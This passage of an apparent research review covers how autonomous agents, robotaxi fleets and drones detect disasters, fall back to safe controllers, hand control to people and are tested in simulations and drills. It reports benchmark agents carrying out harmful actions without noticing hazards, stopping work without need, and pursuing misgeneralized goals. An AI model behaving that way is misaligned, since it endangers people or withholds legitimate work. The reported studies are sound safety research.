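In almost half of the harmful runs across all twelve models, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Harm was most common when the instruction sounded ordinary and the danger was visible only in the image, as would usually be the case for a delivery or driving agent in a disaster. Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings cut harm from 37 to 30 percent. Someone has to think of the danger in advance to give such a reminder, so it might not help with dangers nobody expected.

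Agents also have trouble with problems that appear partway through a job. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical office-type tasks, one safe to complete and one that called for stopping or asking. In 97 of the 263 pairs, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started using its tools. Some agents cancelled a flight before discovering that they couldn't book a replacement. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs; a model that always acted or always refused would have scored zero. In *IS-Bench* (2025), an older test of household planning, GPT-4o finished 81 percent of tasks but only 34 percent safely.

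In the tests of acting agents, the danger comes from the task. Chang and colleagues' scenes also contain every hazard from the start, and 88 percent of the refusals came before the arm moved. These tests therefore provide little evidence about how an agent would behave if a fire broke out after it had been working normally for an hour.

No published experiment seems to give an agent a routine job, start an unrelated disaster around it, and record whether the agent notices and what it does next. Such a test could borrow the paired design of *AgentAbstain*. An agent would assign the same courier orders on an ordinary evening, during a flood, and during a parade that closes the same streets. The flood run would test whether the agent stops sending people into danger, and the parade run would test whether it stops work without a good reason.

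## Experiments on fallback behaviour and handing over to people

An alarm is useful only if the system then does something better than carry on, such as switching to simpler software or passing the decision to a person. Researchers have tested both responses, mostly with one machine at a time.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use software that they don't fully trust. It began as a way to try out new controllers on equipment where a failure could be dangerous. In the design that *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes, a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the machine. A safe controller does something much simpler, such as stopping the machine, and a monitor decides which of the two is in charge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points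 out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the one it replaces. For example, a delivery drone's safe controller only has to land the drone, even if the parcel never arrives.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

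The hard part is deciding when to switch to the safe controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the safe controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A car heading at 30 miles an hour toward a wall five feet away is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. The monitor therefore has to switch while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for how much could change before its next check.

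For a car approaching an obstacle, the rule is to switch when

d < (v + aτ)² / 2b + vτ + aτ² / 2

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, b the braking rate, a the hardest the car can accelerate, and τ the time between checks. Suppose the car is going 15 metres a second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and can accelerate at 3. It needs 22.5 metres to stop. The monitor must switch at about 25 metres if it checks ten times a second and at about 49 if it checks once a second, so a slow monitor has to interrupt the better controller much earlier.

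*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports a test on a realistic computer model of a microgrid, a small local electricity network. A neural network ran the grid, and a monitor could switch control to a simpler controller that performed less well. The grid stayed within the specified safety limits even when the researchers fed the neural network misleading inputs. The monitor switched only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

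A fallback also needs a way to end. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge forever once it takes over. They added a rule for returning control to the neural network, which they retrained after each failure. They tested this on systems including an artificial pancreas and a rover crossing an obstacle field. A delivery app that closes for a flood needs a similar rule for reopening, or its managers will have to improvise one.

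The guarantee covers only the limits that engineers have written down. If those limits leave out obstruction, the monitor will keep a car stopped in front of a fire station.

### Keeping the exits open

Language models that can recognize unlisted dangers may be too slow to act as a Simplex monitor. Sinha and colleagues, whose fast alarm and slow reasoning model are described in the previous section, designed a way for a drone to fly safely while it waits for the slow model's answer.

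The drone constantly plans routes to its destination and to each of several emergency landing areas. When the fast alarm goes off, the drone follows a path that all the emergency routes share, for as long as the slow model might need to respond. In practice, it usually slows down. Once the slow model responds, the drone either resumes its trip or heads for the landing area the model chose.

Sinha and colleagues tested this in 500 simulated package-delivery scenarios. The emergency landing areas were a parking lot and a field, and the plan allowed 1.5 seconds for the model's answer. The drone reached the chosen landing area every time. An earlier fallback method that did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23 percent of scenarios, and a planner that searched for an escape route only after the danger was confirmed succeeded in 15 percent.

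The 100 percent figure measures how often the drone reached the site the model picked, so reaching a bad landing site would count as a success. The figure also depends on an answer time of 1.5 seconds. GPT-4's 19-second answers would have come too late, because each plan in the simulation covered only the next 4 seconds. For flights with a real drone, the researchers used a faster model that took about 3 seconds. When another drone was already on the landing pad, the test drone diverted to a second pad, and when both pads were occupied, it went to a holding area. A keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, but the model correctly let the drone land. These flights show that the method can run on real hardware, but there were too few to estimate a success rate.

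A navigation app could use this idea. If a detector flags a possible fire ahead, the app could keep the driver on the road shared by the fast route and the detour while staff call the fire department. The app would need an answer before the driver reaches the last turn-off for the detour.

### Finding a safe place to stop

Landing areas chosen in advance may be on fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that looks for new landing areas during the flight, before anything goes wrong.

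1. While the flight is normal, a vision-language model marks possible landing places in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs. This takes about 6 seconds.
2. A language model lists general dangers, such as high temperature or people nearby, in 4 to 16 seconds.
3. When an alarm goes off, a small model compares the objects around each point with those dangers in about a hundredth of a second. A planner then finds a route that avoids the dangerous places, which takes just over a second.

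Nearly all of the slow thinking therefore happens before the emergency. The comparison can also treat a combination of things differently from each thing alone. In a room under construction, a walking robot using the method accepted a ladder but avoided a person standing on one.

In a simulated city, a drone had to land on a roof, and some roofs held people, cars or fire engines. FORTRESS produced a safe plan more than 90 percent of the time, and its failures came when every roof had something dangerous on it. Ganai and colleagues compared it with Sinha and colleagues' planner, to which they had added the same roof-finding step. That planner avoided collisions but flew close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. Another planner kept 4 metres away from every object, harmless or not, and often found no route.

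The theory of cautious planning relies on somebody thinking of hazards such as fires in advance, a weakness that FORTRESS partly addresses. When the researchers asked a language model for at least 50 things that could go wrong for a drone in a city, it listed a nearby fire, a toxic gas leak, an explosion and riots, but also parked vehicles and billboards. These extra items could have made the system reject safe places, but accuracy generally held steady or improved as the list grew.

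Performance depended heavily on which small model made the comparisons. The best model on written boating scenes had 97 percent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe scenes), but only 73 percent on data from the walking robot, where a different model reached 90 percent. An operator would have to test the choice of model in each new setting, including a disaster.

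FORTRESS also plans for a single drone, so if a fire sets off the alarm in 50 delivery drones at once, several may have saved the same empty roof as a place to land.

### When a driver has to take over

Many systems fall back on a person. In a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this can go badly. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then gets little practice, yet has to take over when conditions are at their worst. People are also bad at watching for very rare events. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

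Researchers have measured how long drivers need to take back control of partly automated cars, mostly in driving simulators. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies gave drivers an urgent warning. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take back control without time pressure, and the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 280 feet in 2.7 seconds and half a mile in 26 seconds.

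Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily take over well. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues compared drivers who had 5 seconds of warning with drivers who had 7. Those with less time reacted sooner, but their decisions were generally worse. Simulator studies may overstate how well drivers take over, because volunteers expect something to happen.

In a disaster, the slowest drivers matter more than the average driver. If 1,000 partly automated cars reach the same bank of smoke and 1 percent of their drivers need more than 20 seconds to take over, ten cars will travel a long way into the smoke before anyone is driving them. A crash involving one of them could close the road for everybody behind.

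### Advice and remote driving

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so people help it remotely in one of two ways. In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software decides how to drive. In remote driving, the person controls the car directly.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote workers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise. Waymo, Zoox, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility also described theirs as advisers. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo's letter describes one narrow exception to its advice-only rule, in which a specialist can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. By February, Waymo had used this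 only in training.

Remote driving could have helped in the San Francisco blackout, where firefighters had to move a stalled car themselves. Tesla gives moving stalled cars as a reason for having remote driving. But a remote driver has to stay with one car until it is out of the way, and needs a good video link throughout, which a disaster can cut off. Tesla supplied no figures on how often remote driving has worked.

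Advice can tolerate a poor connection better than remote driving can, because the car keeps driving itself. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey that analyses the replies, still treats transmission delay as a serious risk. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. An out-of-date picture could mislead an assistant when a scene is changing fast. In a blackout, though, such delays are trivial compared with the queue, since even the shortest stoppage Waymo reported lasted two minutes.

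All seven companies withheld figures on how often their cars ask for help, which would be the most useful information for planning. Waymo argued that the raw number would mislead because its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers. That is a fair point about ordinary days. During a disaster, a simple improvement might be to remove each question from the queue as soon as the car no longer needs the answer. Waymo didn't say in its letter whether its system does this.

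Waymo disclosed that its 70 or so assistants on duty serve more than 3,000 cars worldwide, or about 43 cars each. Only a specialist team in the United States handles the most complex cases. The assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so they have to understand each scene from scratch, whereas a driver in a simulator has at least been sitting in the car.

Bainbridge's argument applies here in a modified form, because assistants stay in practice by answering questions all day, but mainly ordinary ones. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent, because its software has learned to get around them. As software takes over the routine problems, the ones left for assistants will probably be stranger. Waymo trains its assistants with recordings of real events and recertifies them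 every six months, which should help if the recordings include disasters.

All the companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. His office cites a counterexample: the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a human assistant gave the car wrong information. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but there is reason to expect it, because a car requests advice when it can't reliably interpret a scene, and that also makes it hard for the car to check the answer. It can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but the same check won't catch a false statement about something it has failed to interpret.

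### What the car does when nobody answers

Several companies described what their cars do when the link to the remote centre fails. Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Nuro's come to what the company calls a safe state. But a fallback that starts only when the connection drops would not have helped in the San Francisco blackout, when the remote assistants were reachable but too overwhelmed to answer quickly.

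Aurora's broader rule is that if a specialist doesn't respond, for whatever reason, the truck must remain safe without help, for example by pulling off the freeway. This covers an overloaded centre as well as a broken cable. City streets are harder, because there may be nowhere to pull over and many cars could time out waiting for a response at the same moment.

According to Zoox's letter, the company monitors how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of cars addresses the cause of the queue for help, much as DoorDash's stepwise reductions do for deliveries. These letters are good evidence of what the companies intend, but none of them includes a test in which hundreds of cars needed help at once.

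### Can software learn when to ask?

Most of these systems rely on rules that engineers wrote. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can learn when to hand over control and when to take it back. Its benchmark has 19 tasks, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The agent first masters easy versions of a task alone. It then faces unfamiliar versions, much as a car might face its first blackout, and for the first time has an expert available.

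The benchmark deducts a fraction of the average reward from the agent's score for each step the expert controls. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, the expert would earn 1 point per step, and the deduction is half a point per step. A novice that earns 40 points alone would score 50 by handing over every step. If it handed over only the 40 hardest steps and earned 90 points, it would score 70 after the deduction. The benchmark averages the results over a range of deduction sizes.

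Simple rules often matched more elaborate ones when Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when a novice should ask for help. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 tasks. One of the best triggered requests for help at random, at a rate tuned beforehand. Methods that triggered requests when the novice's confidence was low clearly beat a trained detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 tasks.

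These methods still fall well short of what is possible. The researchers also trained an agent that, unlike the others, could practise with the expert under the test conditions. Its training method brought large improvements in 10 tasks. The agent usually did better when it looked at the scene itself than when it relied on the novice's internal signals, which suggests that learning a task alone teaches an agent little about its own limits. An operator can't have its software practise in a real disaster, but could give it similar practice in a simulation.

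If the cars in a fleet asked for help at random, they would ask no more often in a blackout than on a quiet afternoon. This would avoid a surge of requests, but most of the help would go to cars that didn't need it. The benchmark can't settle this trade-off, because it has one novice at a time and a fixed penalty for help. It also uses programs as experts, and they don't get tired or confused.

The helper may also get worse in a disaster. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) compared methods that let a learning agent consult an existing controller, the expert. They degraded the expert by tuning it badly, biasing its actions or adding noise to its observations. Methods that handed control to the expert during training collapsed when the expert was badly tuned at the time of use. One method did worse than learning without an expert, even when the expert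 was nearly as good as an agent could become alone. These were control tasks with no people involved, so the results don't predict how a remote assistant would perform, but they suggest testing a handover with a poor helper as well as a good one.

### From one machine to a city

The controlled tests and the large-scale evidence barely overlap:

| Fallback | Evidence | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a safe controller | Microgrid model | One system |
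| Keep emergency routes open during slow reasoning | 500 simulated scenarios and a few real flights | One drone |
| Find landing places in advance | Simulated city and a real drone | One drone |
| Hand over to the driver | Timed experiments | One car |
| Ask a remote assistant | San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Hundreds of cars |
| Cut most of the schedule | Southwest's recovery, 2022 | One airline |
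| Reduce the number of robotaxis | Zoox's description of its policy | No published test |

A few Simplex experiments involve several machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that checks each command as the system runs, so even the backup controller can be unverified. The paper proves that the method prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural networks occasionally give unsafe commands, but preventing collisions between cars would not necessarily keep them from blocking a street.

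The Simplex condition could apply to a whole fleet. The state would be the number of cars waiting for help, and the safe controller would be an order to stop taking riders and clear the streets. The operator would have to give that order while its staff could still work through the queue, with a margin for the time the order needs to take effect.

That margin may be too large for the queue to be the trigger. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars and 25 helpers, almost 700 cars were standing still ten minutes after the power failed. If cars need 15 minutes to finish their trips and leave the area, an order triggered by queue length would come too late. The operator would have to use the power failure itself as the trigger and give the order before most of the cars had requested help.

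## Simulations and drills for training and testing

Simulations and drills let an operator practise its emergency plans before a real emergency. An operator that plans to clear the streets as soon as the power fails might otherwise wait years for a blackout to test that plan. A learning system can also use them to train on emergencies that are missing from its records of ordinary trips.

### The agent that ran past the coin

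In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and earns points for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed at random, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies skilfully. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

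The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But running right produced the same reward during training and was apparently easier to learn. A router trained on ordinary trips could likewise learn to choose the fastest route instead of the best one, even if its designers had included a large penalty for fire.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation, as a simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept heading there until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

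A test can easily miss this kind of failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got a moved coin in 59 percent of levels, which looks like partial success, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. A router that ignores fires will also avoid most of them by luck, so testers should compare the router they are testing with one they know ignores fires.

### How many emergencies does training need?

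*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) later showed that 2 percent is not a general rule. It varied the share of training levels in which the right goal and a wrong but easily learned one call for different actions. With random sampling, agents needed that share to be about 10 percent in two games and 1 percent in a third to learn the right goal.

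Training can fail to teach a router to respond to fire if too few of the training trips pass one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a fraction α of training trips pass a fire, and training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, a router that ignores fire can count as fully trained, because ignoring fire lowers the average score by at most α. With a fire on 1 trip in 10,000, that is at most 0.0001, which is easy to overlook.

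One remedy is to choose training levels by regret:

regret = best possible score on this level − the agent's score

A router that ignores fires has almost no regret on an ordinary trip but high regret on a trip past a fire. A program that selects trips with high regret will therefore keep choosing trips past fires until the router learns to avoid them. In the experiments, the best version of this method worked even when only 1 level in 100,000 exposed the wrong goal.

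That version could calculate the best possible score exactly, but a version that had to estimate it from past attempts did worse than random sampling in the most complex game. The method also can't select a fire that its level generator never produces, and it assumes the reward is right in the rare levels. Engineers still have to put fires into the simulator and decide what counts as a good response.

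The order of training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with different targets. A simple ranking predicted the agents' more frequent choice in 90 percent of unfamiliar pairs of objects. Features of the first target stayed attractive after the second stage, and if the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned to value the new feature much less. The mazes were tiny, so the results are only a hint for companies that add emergency training to a finished product. Such a company should at least test whether the old goal returns under unfamiliar conditions.

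Another option is to let the agent ask for help. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that this consistently improved results in CoinRun. However, when the method relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked for help only after it had made a mistake. It didn't seem to represent the coin internally, so passing the coin caused no uncertainty.

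### Searching for scenarios that break the system

Random simulated trips are mostly uneventful, so testers often search for failures directly. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes Foresee, which identifies risky moments in a simulated drive and concentrates further tests there. Across two driving systems, its tests had a failure rate 129 percent higher than that of random tests.

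A search makes failures look more common than they are. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each simulated run the weight

weight = probability of the run in real life ÷ probability of the run in the search

Suppose 1 drive in 10,000 meets a flood, but the search puts floods in half of its runs. Each flood run then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, all in floods, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 50,000 drives. Random sampling would need about 5 million runs to produce as many failures. The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on how accurately flood frequency is estimated.

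Many failures can also come from the same fault. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorted 300 simulated failures of a driving system into three types. The paper didn't examine whether the same failures would occur on real roads.

Once testers have found dangerous scenarios, they can train systems on them. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) rebuilt 53 recorded street scenes as editable 3D models and inserted vehicles on a collision course, each paired with a safe way to swerve or brake. They used 100 of the resulting scenarios to train two driving programs. On a separate simulated test, one program's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent. The 28.2 percent figure may be less reliable than the first, because the researchers reported the program's best version, from after two rounds of training, and further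 training made it worse.

The other program improved only modestly on that test, although its predicted paths had become much better in an open-loop test, which compares a program's plan with a correct one. In a closed-loop test, the program's actions change what happens next, so small errors can build up. Disasters also work this way, since every car that a router sends down a street changes the traffic there.

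Driving software trained in a simulator can fail on a real road. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests of a full-size car on a closed track with a pedestrian dummy. The version given closed-loop training in simulation passed safely in only 2 of 5 trials. On recordings from the track, its plans avoided a collision 65 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before the extra training and 99 percent after open-loop training. Five trials are too few for a firm ranking, but the result is a reason not to release software on simulated scores alone.

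### Generated worlds

Editing recordings of streets can simulate a swerving car, but not a tornado that the fleet's cameras have never filmed. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what a car's sensors would record next. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images.

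Engineers can change the car's actions in a simulated scene, for example to test what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can also rearrange the road, its signals and the other traffic, or set the weather and time of day with a written description. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an escape from a fire, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

The announcement includes no measurements of how the cars drove before and after training in such scenes, so it is evidence that Waymo can simulate a flood but not that its cars handle floods better. Its cars had trouble with floods later that year. In April, one detected floodwater in San Antonio and drove on. In May, the company suspended service in six cities after its cars drove on flooded roads (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). On November 18, it paused service in San Francisco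 because robotaxis that couldn't get through flooded streets had caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

These incidents suggest that simulating water realistically is not enough. The San Antonio car had already detected the flood, so its training needed a score that penalized driving on. One of the San Francisco cars made the opposite mistake. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Scoring in a simulated flood therefore has to penalize blocking traffic as well as driving into floodwater. The incidents don't prove that Waymo's simulations were useless, since the company hasn't published how it used them and the cars might have done worse without them.

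Other developers have published results, mostly from simulations. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that training driving software inside a world model substantially reduced collisions and increased the share of scenarios completed. The researchers built the test scenarios from scenes kept out of training, but they ran the tests in simulation too. If the simulator gives flooded roads too much grip, the software can learn that error in training and still pass, because the test contains the same error.

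A world model used to simulate driving may let a car escape situations that would really end in a collision, because nearly all the recorded driving it learns from ends safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this survivorship bias and tests for it with dashcam footage from just before real crashes. The paper's remedy is to train the world model on accident videos alongside routine ones.

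Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, provide a useful comparison of real and generated data. Their software converts a video from a single dashcam into the six camera views that a driving model needs. They then tested such a model in simulated work zones and other unusual scenes:

| Extra training | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories | 11.1% |
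| The same, plus real footage of rare events | 0% |
| The same, plus partly generated footage of rare events | 0% |

Generated views did as well as real ones by this measure and only slightly worse on an overall driving score. But most of the improvement came from the randomly chosen trajectories. The test may also have been very small, since a collision rate of 11.1 percent could mean 2 crashes in 18 scenes. In that case, the footage of rare events prevented only two crashes.

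### Evacuating a simulated city

A navigation app affects thousands of drivers at once, so testing it for a disaster requires a simulated city. *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas* (2020) models the complete evacuation of Mill Valley and Paradise, California. In Paradise, jammed intersections trapped hundreds of people during the 2018 fire. The paper's scenarios vary the number of vehicles, the spread of departure times, the way drivers choose routes and the traffic rules.

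*Modelling Bushfire Evacuation Behaviours* (2019) describes an evacuation model in which drivers take the shortest path, follow the car in front or use GPS. It cites a claim that drivers' choice of route and destination has the largest effect on clearance time, which is how long it takes for the last car to get out. *Effects of Data Resolution and Human Behavior on Large Scale Evacuation Simulations* (2015) repeats its simulated evacuations with different shares of drivers following instructions.

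To see why that share matters, suppose 6,000 cars leave a town at the same moment. The highway can carry 2,000 cars an hour and a back road 1,000. Drivers without an app all take the highway. One app sends all its users down the back road, which looked faster at the start, while another divides its users to balance the two queues.

| Drivers following the app | Clearance time, all sent to the back road | Clearance time, users divided |
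|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 20% | 2.4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 33% | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 50% | 3.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 80% | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 100% | 6.0 hours | 2.0 hours |

The first app helps while it has few users, but once more than half the drivers follow it, the town would be better off without it. A real app would detect the queue and redirect people, so the last rows are a worst case. How close a real app came to that would depend on how quickly its traffic data updated.

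The result also depends on when people leave. If departures are spread evenly over four hours, only 1,500 cars leave each hour, and the highway can carry them without a queue. Developers who assume calm, staggered departures could therefore conclude that routing hardly matters. They can rarely check such assumptions, because detailed traffic records from real evacuations are usually unavailable.

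Clearance time is a proxy for safety. If the back road runs beside the fire, the fastest evacuation sends 2,000 cars past the flames. The simulation should also record how many people spend time near the fire, and for how long.

### Pricing rides to move the most people

Wang, Ozbay and Bian (2021), in *Modeling and Analysis of Optimal Strategies for Leveraging Ride-Sourcing Services*, modelled ride-hailing between an evacuation region and a safe region during a 24-hour hurricane evacuation of New York. In the model, passengers accept a ride if it is worth the price to them, and drivers work if the pay covers their costs. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary pricing with two versions of an emergency plan, which weight the plan's aims differently. In both versions, drivers in the evacuation region earn at least as much as their passengers pay.

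| Pricing | Trips, slow response | Trips, fast response | Cost, slow response | Cost, fast response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6,382 | 5,591 | −$2,700 | −$2,330 |
| Emergency, first version | 9,756 | 8,038 | $0 | $0 |
| Emergency, second version | 15,838 | 11,913 | $9,844 | $6,124 |

A negative cost presumably means a profit. With a slow response, the first emergency version produces 53 percent more trips than ordinary pricing at no net cost. The second produces almost two and a half times as many trips as ordinary pricing, with a subsidy of about 62 cents per trip.

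The advantage shrinks when people respond faster. The second version then loses a quarter of its trips, while ordinary pricing loses an eighth. Emergency pricing still comes out ahead, and that ranking is more reassuring than the exact totals, which depend on assumptions about how much passengers value rides and what driving costs drivers. In a hurricane, that cost includes danger, which ordinary wages don't reflect.

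Taxi records in the same paper show how uncertain demand can be. During the evacuation before Hurricane Sandy, trips were about 10 percent below their earlier level across the six evacuation zones and 19 percent below it in Zone 1. The counts can't show whether fewer people wanted a taxi or fewer drivers were working.

### Breaking things on purpose

Simulations leave out many of the faults in real equipment and organizations. Engineers can look for those faults by causing small failures in a live system, a practice called chaos engineering. Netflix made it famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In a chaos experiment, engineers first choose a measure that should stay normal, such as the number of films that start playing. They then break one component for a small share of users and end the experiment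 if the measure changes too much.

Disruptions put robotaxi passengers at greater risk than Netflix customers, who might lose a few seconds of a film, but operators can reduce that risk by disrupting information and communication on test equipment. A robotaxi company could delay every reply it sends to an empty car on a closed street and check whether the car parks. A navigation company could add a road closure that only test accounts receive and time how long the router takes to avoid it. Such a test before the 2017 Los Angeles fires could have shown that a delay of an hour or two was too long.

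An airline can test its scheduling software by replaying an old crisis. Southwest, for example, could feed its software the cancellations of December 2022, with each change arriving three hours late. If the software still assigned crews correctly, that would be much stronger evidence that it had been fixed than good performance in a mild storm.

Fault injection usually breaks one thing at a time, inside one company. Joint exercises with emergency services can test how organizations work together. In a tabletop exercise, officials and company staff talk through a scenario and may discover that nobody knows who can order a fleet off the streets. Testing whether anyone answers the hotline when dispatchers call 31 times, as they did in the San Francisco blackout, requires a live drill in which people make the calls.

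### A drill for a robotaxi fleet

Such an exercise could be one of the readiness tests San Francisco has demanded. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 25 remote assistants, as in the earlier queueing example. Thirty real cars drive on closed streets among human drivers, and a simulator runs the other 970. Real and simulated cars send their requests to the same assistants, who know that a drill will happen that month but not when.

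1. The organizers switch off every traffic signal in the district.
2. They cut the data connection to half the cars. They do this by area, because a failed mobile mast affects a whole neighbourhood.
3. The remaining cars start needing help after every 6 minutes of driving instead of every hour, a tenfold rise.
4. City dispatchers call the company's hotline while a fire engine sets out for ten addresses. Volunteers in some of the cars call customer support.

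If the company does nothing special, the earlier formula predicts that the 500 connected cars, which share 25 assistants, will each get an answer every 20 minutes and spend 14 of those minutes waiting. About 350 of these cars will be standing still at any moment. The 500 disconnected cars can't join the queue, so what they do depends entirely on their fallback.

The organizers should fix the pass marks beforehand. These are suggestions:

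| What the organizers measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Emergency decision | Staff stop new rides within 5 minutes of the signals failing |
| Blocked lanes | No car stands in a traffic lane for more than 2 minutes |
| Fire engine | Robotaxis delay no trip by more than 30 seconds |
| Hotline | A person answers every dispatcher within 30 seconds |
| Lost connections | Every disconnected car parks out of traffic within 15 minutes, without help |
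| Dark intersections | No car forces another road user to brake hard or swerve |
| Passengers | Everyone who asks for help reaches a person within 3 minutes |

The two-minute limit for blocked lanes matches California's threshold for a stoppage. The passenger limit is based on the experience of a man stuck in a Waymo during the blackout, who gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked home (Fortune, 2025). A system that misses any target fails the drill, because an average score could hide a single blocked ambulance.

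A fleet could pass the first drill by shutting down whenever anything unusual happens. The organizers should therefore hold a second drill on another day, with a parade, working signals and a full network. To pass the second drill, the fleet has to avoid the parade and keep serving everyone else.

The simulated cars are the weakest part of this design. They put a realistic load on the assistants, but they can't physically block the fire engine, so the drill will underestimate gridlock unless the simulator also delays the engine. Putting all 1,000 cars on public streets would solve this but could cause the harm the drill is meant to prevent.

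### What a clean record proves

Suppose the fleet passes every time. If each drill independently has the same chance p of failure, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes such a run only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table uses the exact formula.

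| Drills without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at four drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 years |
| 20 | 14% | 5 years |
| 60 | 4.9% | 15 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 75 years |

A system could therefore pass every drill for five years and still fail in one blackout out of seven. By the same formula, a system with zero crashes in 18 simulated scenes could still have a collision rate of 15 percent. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 470 drills instead of 300 to lower the bound to 1 percent.

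Cars with the same software and assistants tend to fail together. In China, at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic, according to Semafor. A company may therefore learn little more about a shared fault from a drill with 1,000 such cars than from a drill with one, so it should count either as a single drill. The count should restart after a major software update, unless engineers can show that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

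Simulations can provide millions of runs, and a million runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence, but only under the simulated conditions. If the simulator renders smoke badly, further runs will repeat the mistake and lower the bound without making the cars any safer.

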